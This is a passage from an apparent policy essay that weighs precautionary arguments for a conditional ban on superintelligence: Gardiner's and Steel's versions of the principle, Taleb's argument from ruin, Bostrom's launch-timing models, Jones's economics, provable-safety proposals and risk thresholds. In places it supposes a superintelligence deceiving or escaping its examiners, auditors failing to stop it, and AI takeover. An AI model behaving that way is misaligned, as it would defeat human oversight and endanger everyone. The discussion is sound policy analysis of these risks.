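The second condition, that decision-makers care little about the gains they give up, is the hardest to meet. Gardiner could argue that it holds for climate change because the world economy can bear the cost of cutting emissions. But people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases and end poverty care about those gains a good deal. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

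Advocates can answer that the Statement would leave ordinary AI alone, so only the extra benefits of superintelligence would be lost. This answer is strong if ordinary AI can find the cures. It is a weaker defense of Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would also limit research and training far below superintelligence.

Defenders of the rule can also say that a conditional prohibition only postpones the gains from superintelligence. That is true for humanity as a whole if developers can eventually meet the condition, but anyone who dies while waiting would still miss them. If Roman Yampolskiy is right that nobody can solve the control problem, developers will never meet the condition and nobody will receive the gains.

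The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more radically, as a value judgment that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction seems an obvious example. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary pleasures every day, and it is hard to see why no gain could justify a risk to everyone when ordinary gains can justify a risk to each person. One possible reason is that a company that launches superintelligence would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. The philosopher Simon Caney objects to climate inaction on a related ground, that the rich take most of the benefit from a gamble whose risks fall mainly on the poor.

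Comparing maximin with a rival rule makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a superintelligence that works would bring humanity a benefit *G*, one that escapes control would do harm *C*, and a ban would leave things as they are, which counts as zero.

| | Control works | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | *G* | −*C* |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the ban whatever the size of *G*, because the ban's payoff of zero is better than −*C*. Minimax regret compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and selects the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. The shortfall is *G* if the ban proves needless and *C* if the launch proves fatal, so this rule favours the ban only if the loss from catastrophe is larger than the gain from success. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret for precaution because it counts forgone benefits.

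Most people would probably say that human extinction is a greater loss than utopia is a gain, in which case both rules favor the ban. If the ban ends once developers prove their system safe, the regret is also smaller than *G*, because the benefits are delayed rather than lost. But someone who is dying, or who thinks life without superintelligence is poor and short compared with what it could be, may reasonably put *G* above *C*. Gardiner's condition depends on the choosers' values, and here the choosers disagree. That disagreement makes the Statement's demand for public support more sensible, because scientists can say whether a system is controllable but have no special authority on how much a society should care about what it might gain.

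On a strict reading, superintelligence passes Gardiner's test only if the people choosing share the advocates' priorities. "We simply do not know" loosens the test by roughly weighing how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives against how much one loses by avoiding it, even without probabilities. The essay warns that a society that spent money to eliminate every hazard of unknown odds would soon have nothing left for dangers it knows to be likely. It still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where nobody knows the odds of "genuine catastrophe" and waiting to learn more is imprudent. It names AI among the examples but does not say that the measures should include a ban.

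### Steel's two tests

Steel thinks Gardiner avoided Sunstein's objection only by limiting the principle to cases so easy that almost any rule would give the same answer. When one of its conditions fails, as the second does here for many people, Gardiner's core principle gives no guidance. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

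Steel's own version lets damage, knowledge and remedy be adjusted, and holds that uncertainty must never be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means passing two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution does not also forbid it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

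Steel points out that a minimum standard of evidence does not by itself make a precautionary rule consistent, because the harm from the precaution may also meet the standard. An example is the rule "if a plausible mechanism leads from an activity to human extinction, prohibit the activity until somebody shows that it is safe". A worldwide ban on superintelligence might require threats of force against a nuclear power, which could start a war. Humanity might also die in a pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped. If those mechanisms count as plausible, the rule also prohibits the ban.

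Steel's solution is to set the safety target first and then look for the least demanding standard of evidence at which the rule stops contradicting itself. Advocates of the ban would have to find a standard that the AI danger meets and the dangers of the ban do not. They have a fair chance if the target is preventing extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and few known diseases could kill everyone. They would find it much harder if the target were preventing catastrophe, since a nuclear war would clearly be one.

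Under Steel's efficiency test, a less burdensome alternative is preferable only if it meets the same target. Anthony Aguirre's scheme of licences and safety cases would be less burdensome than a worldwide halt, and Narayanan and Kapoor's audits and monitoring would be less burdensome still. Most advocates of a prohibition think that audits would not stop a system cleverer than its auditors, so they disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor more about what is technically possible than about precaution.

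Steel also has a historical argument for leaning towards precaution. He reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive caution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all, or only a mild measure such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Cases of damaging delay were easy to find. He blames a standing bias that favours influential people's short-term profits over preventing uncertain or distant harm. AI fits this pattern very well. But the excessive precautions in these cases did little damage because they were small and easy to undo, so we can learn less from them about a worldwide ban.

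### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, proposed a different limit with Rupert Read and three other colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They would apply the principle only to risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, and leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, since most risks on either side of a decision are not risks of ruin.

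Taleb and his colleagues argue mainly that a small risk of ruin accumulates when it is repeated. Someone who runs a one-in-a-thousand risk once will almost certainly survive, but someone who runs it 1,000 times has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A gambler can win back money and a town can rebuild after a flood, but ruin is permanent, so later gains cannot make up for it and an average over many rounds is misleading. Taleb and his colleagues conclude that people who want to take a risk of this kind should have to show that it is safe.

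A superintelligence that could disempower everyone is a clear example of the risk that advocates of the precautionary principle have in mind, and companies would build more than one. But the calculation that the total risk grows with each attempt assumes that every attempt carries a new and equal risk. If all the companies use the same training method, the hundredth system adds little danger if the method is safe, and the first may be enough to cause disaster if it is unsafe. Developers could also learn from each attempt and lower the risk of the next, though advocates doubt that they would get the chance.

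Delaying superintelligence can also lead to ruin. A constant yearly chance of extinction from another cause adds up too, and if a controllable superintelligence would reduce that chance, the same arithmetic is a reason not to wait forever, though a much weaker reason not to wait a few decades. The precautionary argument is also only as good as the judgment about what could cause ruin, and Taleb and his colleagues wrote their paper to apply it to genetically modified crops.

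### Tiny probabilities

Anyone who multiplies a harm by its probability can argue against almost anything by assuming a large enough harm. Sunstein wrote in 2003 that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. That is one death on average. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people is eight deaths on average, so by the same reasoning it deserves even more attention. An imaginative person could find a one-in-a-billion route to extinction in most new technologies.

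Some versions of the principle do not require multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. One formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson rules out any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. Taken literally, it would rule out every option. Sunstein similarly argues, in a passage reproduced on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that a universal ban on anything with a 1 per cent chance of significant harm would probably bring life to a halt, and might forbid doing nothing as well.

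The usual reply is that the estimated risk from superintelligence is not tiny. Many experts put it at 10 per cent or more, so a rule could ignore one-in-a-billion scenarios and still apply to superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues describe a more modest position. They say most experts who warn of extinction do not claim that it is likely, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can discount it. That alone would not be enough, because nobody can completely discount a one-in-a-billion scenario either.

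This reply also seems to be in tension with Gardiner's first condition, because it relies on estimates that the condition requires to be unreliable. But someone can know that a probability isn't tiny without knowing what it is. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar growth may be unable to say whether the chance of cancer is 5 per cent or 60, and still be right to say that it isn't one in a billion. Advocates need to make a similar claim about superintelligence and defend it with reasons for expecting control to fail, since a poll of worried experts isn't enough on its own.

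The objection has more force against the wider proposals. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs of DeepSeek-R1's size, although people have used that model and larger ones without losing control of the world. The chance that one more such run ends in extinction is tiny. A limit that low serves as a margin of safety, which is Stewart's second version of the principle, so the question becomes how wide the margin should be.

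### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More, a founder of the movement to overcome human limits through technology (transhumanism), proposed the opposite default in 2004. His proactionary principle places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must rely on science rather than popular fears, account for the harm a restriction would do, including lost opportunities, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

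The case for this default is that societies mostly become safer by trying things. The Encyclopedia's article reports the argument that many inventions that reduced risk exist only because somebody took risks to develop them, and that precaution disrupts the trial and error behind them. This is hard to dispute for medicine or aviation. Trial and error works because the people who make the mistakes, or their successors, are still there to correct them. More's default therefore loses its main support if MIRI is right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could be the last, but keeps it if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will hand over power slowly and can take it back.

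The precautionary principle and More's proactionary principle are closer than their names suggest. More allows restrictions on activities whose harm is both severe and reasonably probable, so someone who believed there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction could support a ban on superintelligence under his principle too. But they would have to make the case first, and companies could keep building until a government accepted that case. More would also require an estimate of what would be lost under the ban, which is needed to apply Gardiner's second condition as well.

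## What would waiting cost?

Disease, old age and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day, or 62 million a year. The strongest argument against banning superintelligence is that it might have saved many of them. Cass Sunstein has pointed out that precautions carry dangers too, and the number of deaths the technology could have prevented would measure the danger of this one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work led many people to worry about superintelligence, has made this case in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Hunt and Yampolskiy drew in *Nautilus*, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well. He thinks humanity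 is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient or give them many more healthy years, but without it they face a small risk of death each day, and those risks add up.

A patient like this may still be right to wait if a better surgeon is on the way. How long to wait depends on how much better the surgeon is and how fast the disease is getting worse.

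### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a successful superintelligence is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and waiting would cut that to 2 per cent. Launching now is then worth 0.9 on average, and launching later is worth 0.98 minus whatever the delay costs. If each year of delay loses a fraction *d* of the value, waiting *T* years pays as long as

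0.98 × (1 − *d*)^*T* > 0.9

The longest delay that pays is:

| What waiting does to the 10% risk | Each year loses 0.5% | Each year loses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it to 2% | 17 years | 4 years |
| Cuts it to 8% | 4 years | 1 year |
| Nothing | None | None |

The bottom row would be the same even if the risk were 60 per cent. A high risk can be a reason never to launch, but it is a reason to launch later only if the delay makes the launch safer.

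Waiting might not make superintelligence safer. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that when it ended developers could make a sudden leap, with no chance for people to learn from the systems in between. Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to prevent such a leap, but the restrictions would have to allow enough safety research to reduce the risk.

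Each year, 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die, or about 0.75 per cent. For people alive today, cutting the risk from 10 to 2 per cent would therefore justify waiting about 11 years.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom asks which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

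In his simplest version, the only choice is to launch now or never. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure has little bearing on a conditional prohibition, which is meant to be a delay. Bostrom's models of *when* to launch are more relevant. In these models, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

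Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, waiting a year lowers it by one percentage point, but 2.5 per cent of people die in that time and miss out on long lives, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of research lowers it by five points, so it is better to wait. The gain shrinks every year, and after 9.4 years it no longer outweighs the deaths. Under Bostrom's formula, it is then better to launch, although the risk is still about 19 per cent.

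Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch, because fast research soon removes the danger and slow research achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Long waits are favoured when research moves at an intermediate pace and the initial risk is high.

Bostrom then adds other things people care about, one at a time:

| What the model counts | 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 50% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 50% risk, not falling |
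|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Also values later years less (3% a year) | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Never launch |
| Also makes life after launch twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Also gives extra years less value in a long life | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Launch now |

The last row allows for people's aversion to risk. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

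If research reduces a 50 per cent risk, the best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years whichever preferences he includes. If it doesn't, the answer changes from "launch now" to "never" and back depending on how patient people are and how much better they expect life to become, and nobody can settle that by measurement.

One of his assumptions overstates the harm of short delays. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, which gives the right average lifespan, but most people die late in life, and today's actual rate is less than a third as high. Putting today's rate into his formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years. That is an overestimate, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

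Bostrom's later models concern the stage at which to pause. He assumes that safety research would go fastest once researchers had a finished system to study. For the first few months they would cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year, then at 25 per cent for another year, and more slowly after that. On these numbers it is often best to hurry to AGI and then pause for a few months to a few years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI were five years away and the risk started at 20 per cent, the best launch date would be 3.7 years earlier than the one the world was heading for.

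Anthony Aguirre wants the opposite order, with a safety plan approved before training begins. The disagreement is mostly about whether people could safely study a finished superintelligence. If it could deceive its examiners or escape from them, the danger would begin before the launch, and the pause would come too late. Bostrom's rates of progress are also assumptions, which he chose to illustrate the idea that safety gains come early.

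Bostrom is closer to the Statement's signatories on testing. In one of his models, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, so developers test it repeatedly and launch only once the results are good enough. This does better than a fixed pause in all eight scenarios he tried. Like the Statement, it makes launch conditional, but its standard of proof is far weaker, since the average risk at launch runs from 4 to 21 per cent. Bostrom accepts that allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

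### Whose lives count?

These results count only people alive today. Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered, and presents it as one part of a more plausible ethics. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

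The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. That seems right, since a politician who leaves debts to the next generation would still be horrified to learn that there will be no next generation.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. He expected readers to take the paper as support for going faster, whatever its caveats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did something like that in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). He summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense.

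The mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier, partly because Bostrom never mentions consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket ban, but he thinks it is reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The Statement's demand for public support is similar.

A majority vote on the launch date could also be unfair, because healthy voters with decades ahead of them could outvote people who are dying. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier. Many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and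 Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Counting future generations changes the answer far more than any of this. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that each second's delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Cutting it from 10 to 2 per cent would therefore be worth a delay of more than 80 million years.

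Bostrom hasn't reversed himself since his 2003 paper, which already says that anyone who cares only about people now alive should put more emphasis on speed, because the benefits must arrive before those people die.

Even on the long view, nobody should wait 80 million years, because a pandemic, a war or some other disaster that a controllable superintelligence would have prevented could wipe out humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the risk of the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the launch risk by more than that year's chance of extinction from something else. If that chance were one in a thousand, and superintelligence would remove it, the break-even delay in the example would be 85 years. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble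 for humanity.

One in a thousand is a high estimate of the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, and superintelligence might not remove all of that risk. So people who care about future generations can support waiting many decades, but only if the wait makes the launch much safer.

### Money and years of life

Critics of a ban point to poverty as the other large cost of waiting. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes people 10 per cent richer and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk figure is illustrative.

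A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to avoid danger, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything is then as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should run the AI. But as people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra spending. Once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, the risk outweighs the gain and society should stop.

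How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists think, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, its cost is 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and society should never switch the AI on.

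Jones also considers a one-time gamble, such as a launch. Under the more cautious assumption about money, people should accept at most a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction to get growth of 10 per cent a year. Even instant, unlimited wealth would raise that only to 7.1 per cent, because money can improve a life only so much. But if the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does, and Jones notes that longer life is measured "in the same units" as the risk of death.

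This explains why Bostrom, who assumes a 35-fold gain in life expectancy, gets such high figures. It also suggests that the case for speed depends mainly on medicine. If superintelligence made people in rich countries much richer but didn't extend their lives much, a risk of more than a few per cent would be too high for them. Jones points out that the poor gain more from extra money and would accept bigger gambles. But poverty is also the problem for which superintelligence is least necessary, since many countries have largely escaped extreme poverty without it.

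Jones acknowledges two omissions that, if corrected, would make his results more cautious. His basic models leave out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. They also count a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people think it is much worse. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* by adding the option of a pause and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that pausing was best in some cases.

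### Could narrower AI deliver the benefits?

Advocates of a ban reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little". He would keep what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that lack at least one of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. His examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He argues that medicine already has plenty of biologists and chemists, and that better tools would let them work much faster.

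He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost". He also says that if superintelligence offers something tools cannot, people can wait until it is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit. "Almost everyone" is too generous, because at the present rate more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait.

In Bostrom's model, a 50-year wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a 10-year wait does now if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. So if Aguirre is right that narrower AI could slow ageing, it would prevent most of the harm of a ban. Bostrom doubts that it would slow ageing quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. But a superintelligence's treatments would face many of the same delays,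 unless it could predict the results of trials well enough to replace them.

The results of 2026 pose a problem for the narrowest version of Aguirre's argument, which would allow only specialised tools like AlphaFold. AI's most striking achievements in mathematics and science that year came from general models, so under such a rule people would have gone without them. Clark was already reporting in his newsletter in February that AI systems had found proofs at the frontier of mathematics. Aguirre's broader version would also allow general systems that don't act on their own, but he admits that a very capable one may be easy to make autonomous.

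The same achievements also support the Statement's signatories, because none required a superintelligence. They suggest that general models below that level can already do a good deal of what people hoped superintelligence would do. This helps Scher and colleagues less, because their treaty would block new models of this kind. But both sides can draw only limited support from mathematics. Progress on proofs, which a computer can check, is a poor guide to how soon anyone will cure Alzheimer's disease, because a new drug has to work in people.

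### Would a ban ever end?

All the delays considered so far have an end date, but Bostrom fears that a ban would harden into a "permaban", so that nobody ever received the benefits. In his account, a government acting in good faith could keep postponing a dangerous launch, just as a swimmer who means to get into cold water can keep putting it off for another minute. The decision-makers would also tend to be neither very old nor very sick, so they would gain from waiting a few more decades. By then, a new generation of healthy decision-makers would be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

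The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company that pauses to do more safety work can wait only until its rivals catch up. A government ban could last longer, particularly if it came from a popular movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Bostrom thinks a well-enforced international ban, the kind MIRI wants, is the most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue in any country.

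In the break-even example, waiting cuts the risk from 10 to 2 per cent, and here we ignore the yearly cost of delay. If a permanent ban is as bad as a catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the ban never ends is below about 8 per cent. If life under a permanent ban is half as good as life with a successful superintelligence, the limit is about 17 per cent.

Most advocates of a ban say they don't want it to be permanent. Aguirre writes that people may later choose to build more powerful systems, once they have the science and institutions to do so safely, and Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Good intentions do little to prevent the process Bostrom describes, but he gives no example of it happening to a whole technology. The American restrictions on encryption did end, although they had lasted for years and were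 defended on national security grounds. Companies had a great deal to gain from lifting those restrictions, and would have even more to gain from lifting a ban on superintelligence.

The claim that a ban would never end is therefore much too strong, but a chance of 8 per cent doesn't seem far-fetched. The chance would be higher if a few dissenting scientists could block a "broad scientific consensus". If Roman Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, the ban would be permanent, but people would lose only a superintelligence that they could not control. A fixed expiry date would prevent a permanent ban, but it would have the same weakness as the six-month pause.

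## What evidence would count as showing safety?

A conditional prohibition could delay superintelligence or forbid it for good, depending on the condition. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for broad scientific consensus. Others who would put the burden of proof on developers ask for a mathematical proof, a risk below some stated number, or a safety case. A system could meet one of these standards without meeting any of the others.

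GPT-4 is a convenient test case for standards of safety evidence. OpenAI released it in 2023, and people have used it for years without anyone losing control of it. If applying a standard to GPT-4 doesn't lead to a sensible verdict, applying it to a superintelligence probably won't either.

### Formal proof

Companies mostly test AI models by looking for bad behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can't show that they have found every failure. Dalrymple's group, which includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, would like AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per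 cent a decade.

Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to provide a safety guarantee for systems above some level of capability. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance.

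Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building the requirement into hardware, with chips that would refuse to run any program that didn't carry a proof of its own compliance. They favor proof because even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check any proof it offers using little compute, so people wouldn't have to trust the machine that wrote it.

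Suppose OpenAI had to prove that GPT-4 never gives harmful advice, which is close to an example that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. The company would need a definition of harm precise enough for a computer, although people often disagree about what counts as harm. It would also need a world model detailed enough to predict what happens to each person who takes the advice, because a painkiller that is fine for most people is dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. OpenAI could try to prove the weaker claim that GPT-4 never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network's weights.

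Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify a network like GPT-4, because its inner workings are too messy. They would use such networks to discover algorithms and then have AI rewrite the algorithms as ordinary programs with proofs attached. Dalrymple and colleagues are more flexible and would let the AI remain a black box as long as a verifier could show that its outputs were safe.

Proof works for narrower jobs. Programmers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and engineers routinely write specifications for robots that must not hit anything. Computer security is another promising case, because the requirement that nobody gets in without valid credentials is easy to write down.

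#### Does AI's skill at proofs help?

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. They thought writing and proving were the hard steps, since people had managed them for the seL4 microkernel only with "gargantuan effort". But AI was getting better at proving theorems, and they expected it to overtake people. That forecast has held up well. By late 2026 AI systems were settling major open problems in mathematics with machine-checked proofs.

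Making proofs easier to produce should do a lot for software security, but much less to settle whether a superintelligence would leave people in charge. A mathematician who gives an AI a problem also gives it the statement to prove, and other mathematicians agree on what the statement means. Nobody knows how to write "don't drive humanity extinct", Tegmark and Omohundro's own example of a complex requirement, as a theorem. A proof checker can catch false steps in a proof but not omissions in the specification.

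AI could also help with the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write parts of the world model for human experts to audit. But the more capable the language model, the less anyone should trust it to describe the dangers fully, and the auditors would be looking for omissions in an enormous document. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in control of the specification, with AI assistance, which limits this problem but loses much of the speed gained by using AI.

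Errors in the world model weaken even a perfect proof. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps guarantees safety with a probability of only (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in 10,000, a proof covering a thousand steps guarantees safety with a probability of about 90 per cent.

Some critics think the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out an elaborate takeover would need an accurate picture of the world, so if the danger is real, an accurate enough model must be possible. That is a good answer to the critics, but it doesn't show that people could understand such a model, and the group concedes that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. They propose instead to require that the system be safe for every way people might behave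 within some broad range. Such a system might have to turn down a great deal of useful work.

Yampolskiy thinks nobody could prove a system safe even if it were safe. He quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

#### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on proof that an AI is safe. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because it would describe a mathematical model, and the real world might differ from that model. Their example is an attack called rowhammer. Someone could prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell, but an attacker can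 still change it by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically.

They also say that proof probably wouldn't be worth pursuing, and that they approve of society taking justified risks. But they ask people to stop because they expect disaster by default. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would bother to discuss the seatbelts.

If MIRI is right about the present danger, developers have reason enough to stop, but its argument doesn't help them decide when to start again. MIRI argues that they are far below the standard for safety without specifying that standard. Its closest answer is the track record and consensus that Scher and colleagues ask for in their draft treaty.

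### A maximum risk

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that a rule will accept. Stuart Russell bases his on a comparison with nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) reports Russell's argument that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell put the figure closer to one in 100 million a year and used the background risk from asteroids as a benchmark. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million annual risk of extinction equals 80 deaths a year on average.

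Regulators already set limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives British nuclear and American aviation limits, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the American limit for nuclear reactors.

| Harm | Highest accepted risk |
|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor's core (US) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant (UK) | 1 in 10,000 a year; "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |
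| Aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Human extinction from AI (Russell's proposal) | 1 in 100 million a year |

The comparison is looser than it looks. Russell's figure for a meltdown is a thousand times stricter than the American limit for core damage. If he had started from that limit and tightened it by the factor he applied to his own figure, he would have reached between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The units also matter, because a rate of one in a billion per flight-hour amounts to a yearly risk of about one in 114,000 for a machine that runs all year.

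Current estimates of AI risk are so high that these differences hardly matter. Researchers' estimates of 10 or 20 per cent became widely known in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Forecasters on Metaculus give much lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 their average estimate gave AI about three percentage points of extinction risk by 2100. Spread over the remaining years, that is one in 2,500 a year, or about 40,000 times Russell's limit. The same paper lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 per cent. Even a risk of exactly 0.01 per cent by 2100 would exceed the limit more than a hundredfold.

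So Russell's threshold would forbid superintelligence on almost anybody's current estimate, as he presumably intends. But people who expect superintelligence to save lives may accept more risk for it than for a nuclear plant, which only supplies electricity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 per cent because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, declines to name his own figure but warns against applying Aaronson's to each new model separately. At 2 per cent per release, the chance of extinction exceeds 50 per cent after 35 releases. A threshold therefore has to cover the whole series of systems, including those of rival companies.

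Koessler and colleagues say that setting a threshold requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of precautions should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty. Because these are largely value judgements, they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make them. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each kind of consequence. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), governments never settled how safe is safe enough, and promoters of AI lowered the standard with talk of an arms race.

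#### Where would the estimate come from?

Choosing a limit is the easy part. Somebody then has to show that a system is below it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear plant could fail. In their tree, catastrophe requires all of the following:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
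- somebody builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- people fail to give the AI safe goals;
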